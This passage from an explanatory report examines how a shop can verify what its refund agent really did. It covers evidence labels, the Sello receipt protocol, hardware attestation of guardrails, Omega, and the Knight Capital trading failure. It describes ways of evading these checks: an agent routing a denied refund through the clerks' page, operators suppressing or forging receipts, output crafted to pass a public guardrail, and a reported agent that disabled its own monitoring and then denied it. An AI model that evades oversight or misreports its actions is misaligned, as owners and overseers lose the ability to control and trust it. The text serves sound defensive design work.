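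Missing execution receipts are somewhat better evidence. If the runtime writes a receipt for every call it makes, and there is none for a refund on order 2291, the shop can record "no refund requested, according to the runtime". That record is reliable only if the runtime reports its calls accurately and every refund request goes through it.

A search can be too narrow. NABAOS accepts a claim that nothing was found if the cited tool call returned no results, which confirms only that one search was empty. If an agent paid a customer $343 twice and the shop searched the ledger for refunds of exactly $686, it would find nothing. The search should cover every refund on the order, whatever its amount and whoever requested it. If the agent can also issue store credit or use a second payment company, the shop has to search those records too.

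Suppose the guardrail denies the refund at 10:00 on Monday and the payment company posts every accepted refund within 24 hours. A search at 11:00 on Monday that finds no refund shows very little, because a refund accepted at 10:01 might not be posted yet. If a search at 10:00 on Wednesday finds none, the company accepted no refund on the order before 10:00 on Tuesday, but it may have accepted one in the 24 hours before the search.

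No search can verify that the refund will never happen. The shop can repeat the search each night to extend the verified period, but it can rule out the refund only once a refund is impossible. This could be because the payment company accepts no refunds more than 180 days after a sale and the last possible posting date has passed.

The shop should also test whether its search can find a refund. It could issue a one-dollar refund on a test order through each route it knows about and check that the search finds them all. If the search misses one, an empty result for order 2291 is weak evidence that no refund was issued.

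If a refund appears after a denial, the reference in the ledger can help show whether the agent or a clerk issued it. But an agent that used the clerks' refund page would leave a clerk's reference, so the shop would also need to ask the clerk named on the refund.

### Labels for the $686 refund

Suppose the supervisor approves the refund on Monday morning and the reply from the payment company gets lost. The shop's evidence could develop like this:

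| Time | Evidence | What the shop can record | Label for "refund made" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | The decision point returns "allow" | The shop permits the refund | Unknown |
| Monday 10:07 | The runtime's receipt shows a request and no reply | The runtime sent a request | Unknown |
| Monday 10:08 | The agent writes "I have refunded $686" | The agent claims a refund | Agent-reported |
| Monday 10:15 | The payment company answers a direct query with "accepted, not yet posted" | The company has accepted the request | Unknown; the acceptance is confirmed by the receiving service |
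| Tuesday 9:00 | The ledger contains one refund of $686 with the runtime's reference | The company posted the refund | Independently verified, as of Tuesday 9:00 |
| Friday 9:00 | The ledger shows that the bank returned the money | The refund was posted and then reversed | Independently verified as reversed |

The agent's message at 10:08 adds a claim to the record but no evidence about the ledger. At 10:15 the shop learns only that the request was accepted. Labelling the refund as confirmed at that point would be the same mistake as treating the control-panel light as proof of the valve's position.

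If the guardrail denies the refund instead, the claim to be labelled is "no refund made":

| Time | Evidence | Label for "no refund made" |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | The guardrail's log contains "deny" | Unknown |
| Monday 10:01 | The agent writes "I have not made a refund" | Agent-reported |
| Monday 10:30 | The runtime, which writes a receipt for every call, has none for a refund on this order | Recorded by the runtime, up to Monday 10:30 |
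| Wednesday 10:00 | A search of all payment records finds no refund on the order | Independently verified, up to Tuesday 10:00 |

The shop can use these labels when it writes to customers. On Monday at 10:15, an accurate message would be "The payment company has accepted your refund and should post it by tomorrow." Once the refund is posted, the program that reads the ledger could write the confirmation without involving the model, copying the amount and date from the entry.

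## Sello: receipts signed by the service that received the call

If the shop pays a hosting company to run the refund agent, it has less reason to trust the runtime's receipts. The hosting company could sign a false receipt or omit the receipt for a forbidden refund. The payment company is better placed to record the refund because it receives the request itself and isn't controlled by the agent or the hosting company.

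*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which every service that an agent calls signs a receipt for what it observed. Figuera compares it to Apple's Find My network. An AirTag can't report its own position over the internet, so passing iPhones send encrypted reports that only the tag's owner can read. Figuera is an independent researcher, and his paper is a draft dated May 30, 2026. It gives an informal argument for the protocol's security but no formal proof.

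### Key pairs and public logs

The payment company signs each Sello receipt with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, as with execution grants. For encryption, anyone can use the shop's public key to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the shop's private key.

The receipts go into a transparency log, a public list whose operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. The log's software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, called the root. Changing any entry would change the root. To show that the log contains a receipt, the operator supplies an inclusion proof, the other hashes needed to recompute the root. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes. Independent organisations called witnesses sign each root,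 so the operator can't quietly swap in a different list. The design comes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites.

### One refund, from token to receipt

The agent has an authorization token, a signed text that services accept as permission to act for the shop. In Sello, the token also contains the shop's public encryption key and can list the logs that the shop trusts. A $686 refund would go like this:

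1. The agent sends the payment company the refund request and the token.
2. The payment company verifies the token issuer's signature and takes the shop's public key from the token.
3. It makes the refund or refuses it.
4. It writes a receipt with the type of action, a hash of the request, a hash of its reply, the time, and a status of "success", "error" or "denied".
5. It encrypts the receipt with the shop's public key.
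6. It adds a readable header containing a hash of the token, the log's address and an identifier for its own signing key. It then signs the header and the encrypted receipt together.
7. It sends the result to the log, which returns an inclusion proof.

To find the receipt later, the shop hashes its own copy of the token and asks the log for entries with that hash. For each entry, it confirms the log's address, verifies the inclusion proof, looks up the payment company's public key in a registry and verifies the signature. It decrypts and reads the receipt only after these checks.

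The shop's key has to be inside the token because the agent delivers it. If the agent sent the key separately, a compromised agent could substitute its own, and the shop couldn't read the receipts. Changing the key inside the token invalidates the issuer's signature. Figuera presents putting the key in the token as Sello's central new mechanism and found no earlier example in the token standards he searched.

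The receipt doesn't contain the refund amount unless the payment company puts it in an optional field, so the shop needs a copy of the request from somewhere else, such as the agent's transcript. If the transcript shows $68.60 but the payment company received $686, the hash of the request in the transcript won't match the hash in the receipt. The shop then knows the transcript is wrong, but it doesn't know the real amount.

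### When a thief has the service's key

Suppose a thief copies the payment company's signing key on March 3, and the company finds out and revokes the key on March 10. On March 12 the thief signs a false receipt and dates it March 1. If the shop relied on the date in the receipt, it would accept the forgery because that date is before the key was revoked.

Sello instead uses the time when the log added the receipt. The thief can write any date inside the receipt but can't backdate the log entry. The log added this receipt on March 12, so the shop rejects it. Genuine receipts from February remain valid because revoking a key doesn't cancel all its signatures.

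Forgeries that the thief logged in the week between the theft and the revocation still pass. The company could set the revocation date back to March 3, but the shop would then also reject the genuine receipts from that week. The shop may also accept forgeries for a short time after March 10, because Sello lets owners use a saved copy of the registry for up to 24 hours.

### What the hosting company can't fake

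Figuera assumes a powerful adversary. It controls the agent, the runtime, the network around them and all the operator's records, and it can read the public log and submit anything to it. It doesn't have the services' signing keys or the owner's private key, and at least one of the services that the agent calls is honest. Under these assumptions, the hosting company's options look like this:

| Attempt by the hosting company | Result |
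|---|---|
| Write a receipt for a refund that never happened | The shop rejects it because the signature is invalid |
| Alter a receipt in the log | The signature and the signed root no longer match |
| Replace the shop's key in the token | The payment company rejects the token |
| Stop the receipt from reaching the log | Fails if the payment company connects to the log directly |
| Read the receipts | Fails, but the company can find and count the entries for any token it has |

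Receipts signed by the receiving service improve on receipts from the runtime. If the guardrail denies the $686 refund and the runtime dispatches it anyway, the payment company's receipt would show this even if the hosting company deleted its own logs.

But the list of assumptions leaves out the token issuer's key. If the hosting company issues the tokens itself, it can put its own encryption key in a valid token. The payment company would then encrypt the receipt for the hosting company, under a token hash that the shop doesn't know to look for. The shop should issue the tokens itself or choose an issuer that the hosting company doesn't control. The shop also has to trust whoever runs the registry, because a false entry there could assign the thief's key to the payment company.

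### Refunds that leave no receipt

Sello records only calls to services that take part, so an owner who finds no receipts can't tell whether the agent did nothing or acted somewhere else. Figuera calls this weakness the suppression attack. If the agent deletes files on its own machine, there is no service to sign a receipt. The log also stays empty if the agent pays the customer through a second payment company that doesn't use Sello.

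The agent could also use the clerks' refund page. The request would then arrive with a clerk's credentials and no Sello token, so the payment company would not have the owner's key it needs to encrypt a receipt. To prevent this, the company would have to refuse every refund request that comes without a token, including the clerks'.

As a possible remedy, Figuera suggests that a few chosen services could publish regular "heartbeat" receipts during a session, whether or not the agent called them. A missing heartbeat would suggest that someone was blocking receipts. He hasn't built this, and concedes that the operator might block the heartbeats too. Heartbeats also wouldn't reveal the refund made through the clerks' page, because they would continue normally while the agent used that page.

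### False and premature receipts

The payment company can sign a false receipt, by mistake or because it is working with the hosting company. Figuera proposes comparing receipts from several services, since a real action often involves more than one. For example, the customer's bank could sign a second receipt when the money arrives. This helps only if the bank takes part and is independent of the payment company. If a refund has only one receipt, the shop must rely on the payment company's honesty. Even then, a false receipt signed by the payment company would give the shop useful evidence in a dispute, unlike an unsigned reply.

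An honest payment company can also report success too early. Sello's status field has no value for "accepted, not yet posted", so a valid receipt can show "success" for a refund that fails overnight. Sello produces one receipt per call and doesn't require another if the outcome changes. The company could explain the delay in an optional field, but the shop's software would have to support that field.

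A receipt with the status "success" therefore supports only the label "confirmed by the receiving service". If the shop can already query the ledger, Sello's main advantage is that the payment company can't later withdraw or rewrite what it signed. The owner also gets one format for every participating service, which is more useful for an agent that calls thirty services than for one that only issues refunds.

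### Valid receipts with some missing

If the log contains 20 receipts for the agent's token but returns only ten, all ten still pass every check. An inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the log, but not that the log has returned every matching receipt.

Figuera identifies three ways this could happen. The log's operator could leave out receipts, deliberately or by accident. The log could contain a receipt that its search index doesn't cover. This second case is a practical problem with Rekor, the public log that Sello uses as its reference, because Rekor doesn't index arbitrary header fields and so may not support searches by token hash. Finally, the owner could search a different log from the one the service used.

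A chain of receipts, each containing a hash of the one before, solves only part of this. Farley (2026) points out in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* that removing a receipt from the middle breaks the chain, but removing the latest ones leaves every remaining link and signature valid. The latest receipts are often the ones an operator would most like to hide. To detect their removal, a reader needs a signed count of the receipts, stored where the issuer can't later change it.

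An owner who needs the full set of receipts has a few options. The log's operator could sign a statement that its search results are complete up to a given log size, but Sello doesn't yet specify such a statement. The owner could download and search the whole log, which takes a lot of resources but prevents the operator from leaving anything out. Services could also send each receipt to several independent logs, so that all the operators would have to cooperate to hide one.

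Even a complete download contains only the receipts that services submitted, so a shop that wants to know whether a denied refund went through anyway still has to search the payment ledger.

### Half a millisecond per receipt

Figuera timed Sello on an Apple M2 laptop. Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28. Verifying 100,000 receipts in a batch would take about 32 seconds of processor time. Each signed receipt is 467 bytes, whatever the size of the request, because it contains only hashes of the request and reply.

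These figures show that the cryptography adds little overhead, but they don't include network delays. The test log ran in the same program as the rest of the test, so no receipt had to travel to a public log and wait there for its inclusion proof. Figuera recommends that services answer the agent at once and submit the receipt in the background. The customer then doesn't wait, but if the payment company's software crashes after the refund and before the submission, the receipt may never reach the log, which would leave another gap in the set even though no one was dishonest.

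### Who signs in other projects

Several other projects produce signed receipts for agents' actions, but in most of them, whoever runs the agent also holds the signing key. In Agent Receipts, the agent's platform signs. In Pipelock, a separate program next to the agent's runtime signs, but the operator runs that program too. According to Figuera, Pipelock's developers planned to add signatures by an independent witness but had not done so as of May 2026.

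Farley's format records access decisions. Whoever issues the decision signs the receipt, and this is often the operator of a proxy between the agent and its tools. Farley warns that an "allow" receipt is not evidence that the tool ran.

*Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* (Michalak, 2026) puts the key in a gateway outside the agent's process but on the side of the company that deploys the agent. The gateway can send its receipts to a public log. Michalak calls them "Agent Execution Receipts", which is misleading because the gateway must sign and save the receipt for a permitted action before it forwards the request. The shop could therefore have a valid execution receipt for a refund request that never reached the payment company.

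Signet comes closest to Sello. The agent's side signs each call, and since version 0.4 the tool server can sign its response with its own key. Figuera's comparison still lists Signet as having no receiver-side signing and doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that Signet's listing on Glama, a directory of tool servers, recommends server signatures "when you control both sides". If one company holds both keys, the second signature adds little. Farley similarly argues that a different key isn't enough for supporting evidence unless the reader knows it belongs to someone the signer doesn't control.

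But if the payment company ran its own Signet server, its signed response would seem to meet Figuera's definition. Sello's novelty would then be that it combines a service's signature with encryption to the owner and a public log.

| Project | Who holds the signing key | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Signet | The agent's side, and optionally the tool server | Version 0.11 |
| Agent Receipts | The agent's platform | Latest code change found dates from May 2026 |
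| Pipelock | The agent's operator | Available in May 2026, without an independent witness |
| Farley's draft | The issuer of the decision, often a proxy's operator | Revised in August 2026; expires in March 2027 |
| Michalak's draft | A gateway on the deployer's side | Expired in October 2026 |
| Sello | The called service | Early draft with working code |

Farley and Michalak each submitted their draft to the IETF as individuals.

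### Why a payment company would bother

Services have to do the work in Sello, but the owner gets most of the benefit. Figuera writes that adoption by services "is zero" in 2026 and sees no present reason for them to adopt it. Sello's documentation shows how to add receipts to a tool with a few lines of code, so the programming is probably not the main obstacle. A payment company would also have to protect a signing key, maintain a connection to a log, and accept that signed receipts of its mistakes could be used against it.

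Figuera suggests that regulators could require services to issue receipts, payment systems for agents could pay only services that issue them, or owners could pay more for services that do. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, but ordinary logs would probably meet that requirement unless regulators specify a receipt format. Figuera also suggests encrypting receipts for both the owner and a regulator, so that the regulator could read them without the owner's help. A large customer could demand receipts in its contract with the payment company, though a small shop rarely has enough bargaining power to do so.

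There is no sign so far of a public deployment or an independent security review. Sello's developers list two tasks as future work: verifying inclusion proofs from the live Rekor log and managing services' identities in production. The latest Python package, dated June 16, 2026, covers only the service's side. A shop can try the whole procedure with a local test log, but to get a receipt for a real refund, it would need a payment company willing to sign one.

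## Proof-of-Guardrail: hardware evidence that a check ran

A shop that can't get signed receipts from its payment company can still ask for evidence from the company that hosts its agent. Suppose the host advertises that its refund agent runs behind a well-known open-source guardrail. The shop sees only the agent's answers, and most of them would look the same if the host had misconfigured the guardrail, weakened one of its rules or left it out. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for the host to prove that the guardrail ran.

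Inspecting the agent instead would require both sides to agree on an inspector, and the company may regard its agent's instructions as a trade secret. Asking the agent wouldn't settle the question either, because the agent could answer falsely. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed its own monitoring and then denied it, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

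### Measuring code in a protected environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the other software on the machine. A program in a TEE runs in its own protected compartment, called an enclave. Phones use TEEs to check fingerprints, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for AI agents, TEEs guarantee that outsiders can't change the code while it runs or read its data.

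The shop can't look inside the enclave, so isolation alone wouldn't help it. For this reason, when an enclave starts, the platform computes a hash of the loaded program, called the measurement. Changing one line of the program changes the measurement. Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose enclaves Jin and colleagues used, lists separate measurements for the whole image file, the operating system's kernel with its start-up code, and the application.

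Remote attestation lets a remote party check the measurement. The program asks the platform for an attestation document, which contains the measurement and is signed with a key that the program's developer can't access. A chain of certificates links this key to the platform's operator, such as AWS or the chip maker Intel. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* explains how other parties can validate a document from an AWS enclave.

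This lets the shop check the protection condition from outside. The hosting company can still alter the guardrail, but the measurement will then no longer match.

### From start-up to the user's check

Jin and colleagues put the guardrail in a wrapper, a public program that stands between the agent and everything it receives or produces. For the shop, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The hosting company packs the wrapper, the guardrail and its settings into one image file.
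2. The enclave loads the image, and the platform records its measurement, m.
3. The wrapper then loads the company's private agent. Because this happens after the measurement, m contains no information about the agent.
4. The shop sends a message, x. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the guardrail and produces a response, r.
5. The wrapper computes a hash of the message and response together, d = Hash(x, r), and requests an attestation document. The platform signs m and d together.
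6. The shop receives the response and the document. It verifies the signature, compares m with the measurement it expects, and recomputes d from the message it sent and the response it got.

The last step takes about 5 milliseconds and needs no connection to the hosting company or AWS.

The platform signs whatever value of d the program supplies, so a program written to deceive could supply the hash of any text. The value is useful as evidence only because m identifies the program and anyone can read its published code to see how it computes d.

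The shop also has to get the expected value of m from a source it trusts. Ideally, it builds the image from the published code and computes the measurement itself. If it takes the value from the hosting company, it learns only that the company's two statements agree. Every update to the wrapper changes m, so the shop has to repeat this work or rely on someone who does.

### Which answer the proof covers

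The hash d ties the proof to one exchange. If the company edits the response after the guardrail has passed it, the recomputed hash won't match d. The shop can also add a random number to its message to prevent the company from reusing an old proof, because no earlier document could contain the hash of that message.

The version for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages on its owner's behalf, lacks part of this protection because the agent requests the attestation itself and d covers only the response. A proof for "Yes, that is within the limit" would be equally valid whether the question was about $50 or $686. The shop could address this by asking the agent to repeat the question and the random number in its answer.

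Jin and colleagues print a Telegram conversation in which a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched digital token. The agent advises against it and says that the attestation contains "the exact response above". But the displayed answer begins "No. You should not put the entire $20,000", while the attested text begins "No. Do not put the whole". The difference is harmless, but it means the proof doesn't cover the words the user read. A user who accepted the agent's description of the proof instead of computing the hash would miss the mismatch. The agent's summary also gives only the application's measurement, so the user would need the full document to check the other measurements.

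In this version, users get a proof when they ask for one or when the agent decides to offer one. A dishonest company could answer ordinary messages with an unguarded copy of the agent and send only the requests for proof to the enclave. The shop should therefore ask for a proof with every answer it plans to rely on.

### Tests on OpenClaw agents

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation document in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. These trials show that the software compares the right values, but none involved an attempt to bypass the guardrail while it was running.

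They then measured delays with two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 is a language model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and Loki extracts factual claims from an answer and checks them by web search. The agent used GPT-5.1.

| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing the answer in that test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
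| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Writing the answer in that test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |
| Creating the attestation document | None | 0.10 s | |

The paper gives an average increase of 34%, which matches the first two rows, but the average of all four is about 30%. Individual times varied widely, so the exact percentages matter less than the seconds added. The enclave added about one second to an answer with the safety check and about five seconds to one with the fact check, due to encryption and relaying network traffic in and out of the enclave.

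The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that could run OpenClaw. That is 18.5 times as much, or roughly $140 a month instead of $8. The enclave needs a larger machine because it keeps the whole guardrail, with its operating system and supporting software, in memory. A company that already rents a large server would see a smaller difference.

In the experiments, Llama Guard ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent each check to a copy of the model through OpenRouter, a commercial service. The proof therefore covers the code that requested a verdict but not the model that produced it, which ran on a computer that nobody had measured. Jin and colleagues note that the wrapper can verify it has reached the genuine service, and they leave users to decide whether to trust that service.

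### A guardrail that ran and was wrong

A valid proof supports the claim that the published guardrail code ran before this response, but it doesn't show that the guardrail's verdict was correct. The paper reports that Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe messages, and that 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. Loki caught 81% of the false statements but also rejected 39% of the true ones. The hosting company could have supplied a valid proof for each of these mistakes.

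A malicious developer can also deliberately trick the guardrail. The guardrail has to be public for anyone to recognise its measurement, so the developer can run a private copy and rewrite the agent's output until it passes. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers while presenting a genuine proof. They warn against interpreting or advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. A fixed refund limit would be harder to fool with clever wording than a model such as Llama Guard.

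Their remedy is for users to accept proofs only for guardrails the community regards as best practice. They expect most casual users to rely on that judgement, since few will study the code. This seems realistic, but it means users can trust a proof only as far as they can trust the reputation of the guardrail it names.

A flaw in the wrapper could undermine even the first claim. The platform measures the program only when it loads, so the measurement stays the same if the private agent later manages to run its own commands inside the enclave. In the OpenClaw version, a small server in the enclave obtains an attestation document for any text it receives. If the agent's commands reached this server, they might get a valid proof for text the guardrail never evaluated. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private agent to prompts and other material that can't execute, which would rule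 out agents that depend on custom code.

### From a proven check to a proven refund

Suppose the guardrail denies the $686 refund, and the agent tells the shop, "I have not made a refund." The hosting company supplies a valid proof for this answer. The proof contains hashes of the program, the question and the answer, but it has no field for the verdict or the agent's tool calls. If another of the company's servers had sent the refund anyway, the proof would be identical.

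Koch suggests asking, for any control, whether a third party can later determine which policy fired, whether the declared guardrail ran, and who owned the decision. The proof shows only that the declared guardrail ran.

The wrapper can do more than the proof records. In the OpenClaw version, it intercepts both the model's messages and its tool calls, and reading the code shows how it handles calls the guardrail rejects. But both guardrails in the experiments judged text. The wrapper also can't stop a refund that doesn't pass through it.

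To get evidence about the refund itself, the shop would need to run more of the system inside the enclave, starting with an executor that requires a valid decision and is the only component with the payment company's password. Attestation can help keep the password there. Anjuna's *AWS Nitro Cryptographic Attestation* describes how AWS's key service won't use a key unless the enclave's measurements match the key's policy. The shop could encrypt the password under such a key, keep control of the policy, and never give the hosting company a readable copy of the password.

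The enclave would also have to log every request and reply, and include a hash of the log in the attestation document. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that combines several of these elements. Its policy engine runs inside the protected environment but outside the agent's reach. It evaluates each call to a tool or another agent, then forwards the call or returns an error. The policy can limit a call's arguments and the number of calls, so a limit of one refund would stop the agent from splitting a $686 refund in two. Omega records calls and decisions in a tamper-evident log and returns the relevant part with the result.

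Bodea and colleagues used a program for checking security protocols to prove that a valid Omega report can come only from a genuine Omega system, assuming that the hardware's attestation works. However, the prototype they tested lacked the hardware privilege levels meant to keep agents away from the policy engine. Their performance figures therefore exclude the overhead of one of the system's main protections, which they estimated separately.

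*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a system for high-performance computing clusters that directly attests whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from the job it is allowed to do. This is closer to what the shop wants to know, but it still depends on which actions the system can observe.

With the executor, the password and the log all in the enclave, the hosting company could no longer rewrite the runtime or its log unnoticed, so the shop could label a refund request "recorded by the runtime" with more confidence. But the hosting company could still start two copies of the enclave and hand over the log from only one. Both copies would have the right measurement, so both could use the password. To detect this, the shop would need a count of refunds kept elsewhere, for example by the payment company.

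Bodea and colleagues want Omega to account for the effects of external actions, but they don't include external services, such as the payment ledger, among the components that the user can trust. To confirm the refund, the shop would still need the ledger or a receipt signed by the payment company, as in Sello.

### Trust in the hardware maker

This evidence depends on the platform that signs it. Jin and colleagues assume that AWS's hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server between customers, measures code correctly and protects the signing keys. An attacker who obtained a signing key could produce a document for a guardrail that never ran, and it would pass all the shop's checks.

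Jin and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the developer already relies on AWS to run the agent and needs no additional auditor. The shop may not have chosen AWS, but it is probably still better off trusting AWS than the hosting company, because AWS has much less to gain from a false claim about one customer's guardrail. That advantage would largely disappear if Amazon sold the agent, because Amazon would then both make the claim and sign the evidence for it.

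Bodea and colleagues likewise assume that the hardware works correctly. They exclude physical attacks and side channels (clues such as timing that can leak a secret from a protected program). Excluding physical attacks matters more when a hosting company runs agents on machines in its own building than when it rents servers from AWS, because a company that rents has no physical access to the processor.

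## Automated trading: checks outside the trading program and confirmations from the exchange

US stockbrokers already have much of what the shop lacks. The exchange tells the broker what happened to each order, and since 2011 a federal rule has required brokers to check orders before they reach the market. Most trading programs are not language models, but like the refund agent, they can act faster than anyone can supervise them, and their own records of what they did can be wrong. Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because some of its checks ran too early to catch an error and the rest could not stop it.

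### 212 orders and 4 million trades

The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the failure. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) contains the SEC's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled.

Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split "parent" orders from Knight's other systems into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges and other trading venues. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router sends child orders for 100 at a time, it has to subtract each completed trade from the 1,000 and stop at zero.

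An old SMARS function called Power Peg once kept such a count. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending child orders no matter how many shares it had already bought.

In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new retail trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work.

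On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag triggered Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, the defective code processed 212 parent orders and sent millions of child orders. These led to more than 4 million executions (completed trades), or about 19,000 for each parent order, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of other stock it had sold but didn't own. Its trades also moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price changed by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

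### Why Knight's controls did not stop the router

Knight checked for erroneous orders only before they reached SMARS. The 212 parent orders were ordinary customer orders, so they passed those checks. The error arose afterwards, inside the router. In the shop, this would be like approving one refund and having the runtime send it 19,000 times.

Another control limited how far an order's price could be from the best price on the market. It didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212. It also couldn't have stopped the router from buying far too many shares at a normal price.

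Knight's systems put trades that they couldn't match to an unfilled customer order into a holding account, the 33 Account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no software blocked new orders when the total passed it. Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, displayed positions only after the trades. Senior staff noticed a large position building up in the account when the market opened, but PMON didn't display the account's limit or send automatic alerts, and its reports became inaccurate when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly identify the source of the large position.

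Another part of Knight's order system had correctly recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router, SMARS, which kept trading. Accurate records of outcomes can stop further actions only if a program that controls those actions uses them.

Staff could also have found the fault before the market opened. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails about other orders affected by the same missed server. The emails named SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

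Once the trading began, technicians searched for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused Power Peg to run on those too. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A shop whose refund agent malfunctions should disable the executor's password before looking for the cause, because it can disconnect the agent without knowing what went wrong.

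### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without any check by the broker. The SEC ended this practice in November 2010 by adopting Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It covers a broker's own orders as well as its customers'. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's financial controls must be reasonably designed to reject two kinds of order:

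- orders that would take the customer or the broker over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders that appear erroneous because of their price or size, or because they look like duplicates.

The first check has to include unfilled orders. Suppose a broker has a limit of $2 million, holds $1.5 million of stock and has unfilled orders for another $400,000. The broker should reject a new order for $200,000, because it could take the total to $2.1 million. A check that counted only completed trades would give a total of $1.7 million and let the order through. Some of Knight's position limits had this fault.

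The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. A customer can write its own trading program but can't operate the financial checks on it. The broker may hand over certain regulatory checks by contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but the broker providing market access remains responsible for the whole system.

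Brokers can also use another company's software for the checks. According to the National Law Review, SEC staff allow this if the broker keeps exclusive control and doesn't simply accept the vendor's description of how the software works. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of inspection findings by the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes firms that failed to meet these conditions by letting a trading venue set their financial limits.

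The rule fits the four conditions for stopping an action fairly well:

| Condition | Requirement in the rule | Knight on August 1, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Controls apply to the orders of the broker and its customers | Checks before SMARS covered parent orders, but no adequate check covered the child orders |
| Binding | The broker rejects a forbidden order before it enters the market | PMON and the $2 million limit had no connection to order entry |
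| Match | Checks consider price, size, duplicates and total exposure | No control compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it |
| Protection | The broker has exclusive control and restricts access to its trading systems | Nobody tampered with the controls, and a fault in Knight's own code was enough |

When a broker uses its own trading program, exclusive control of the check doesn't separate it from the program, because the broker controls both. The rule doesn't expressly require separate software either. The SEC criticised Knight for lacking adequate controls at the last point before its orders reached the market, but seems to have accepted that these controls could be inside SMARS, Knight's order router. A separate program would still be safer, since a bug in the router could disable a check in the same code.

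The rule is also less strict than the four conditions, because "reasonably designed" controls can fail occasionally without the broker violating the rule. It doesn't specify what should happen when a check times out, although a broker that sent unchecked orders after every timeout would have trouble defending that design.

Brokers must also review their controls every year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply. Knight went through this process five months before the failure. Its first assessment had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but hadn't covered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. An auditor who reads only a guardrail's log would likewise miss a malfunction in the system that carries out the guardrail's decisions.

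Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, a small amount compared with its trading loss. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### How a broker learns what happened to an order

Many brokers and exchanges communicate in FIX, a standard message format. Each order has an identifier, and the exchange replies with execution reports that repeat the identifier and give the order's status, the number of shares traded so far and the number still open. The main statuses are:

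| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| New | The exchange has accepted the order, and no shares have traded |
| Partially filled | Some shares have traded, and the rest of the order is open |
| Filled | All the shares have traded |
| Pending cancel | The exchange has received a request to cancel but hasn't completed it |
| Canceled | The exchange has closed the order, and any untraded shares won't trade |
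| Rejected | The exchange has refused the order |

The FIX protocol has separate statuses for a request to cancel and a completed cancellation. A program has to read the quantities as well as the status. If 300 of 1,000 shares trade before the exchange cancels the rest, the final status is "canceled", but the buyer owns 300 shares.

FIX also makes missing reports detectable. Each message on a connection has a sequence number, and the two sides send "heartbeat" messages when they have nothing else to send. If message 57 is lost, the next message, even if it is only a heartbeat, has the number 58, so the receiver detects the gap and requests a resend of 57. Sello's receipts do not have sequence numbers.

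A trading program can receive a correct report and still process it wrongly, so a broker can ask the exchange for a drop copy, a second stream of the same reports that goes to a different system over its own connection. The trading program can't change or delete anything in this stream. Drop copies also help brokers whose customers connect directly to an exchange, because Rule 15c3-5 requires the broker's surveillance staff to receive execution reports immediately after a trade. The rule doesn't mention drop copies by name.

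A third record comes from clearing. US exchanges send their stock trades to the National Securities Clearing Corporation, a clearing house that stands between buyers and sellers and works out what each firm owes. Brokers then reconcile their books by comparing their records with those of the exchange and the clearing house and investigating any difference. The shares and money normally change hands on the next business day.

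### An order that the program wrongly counts as cancelled

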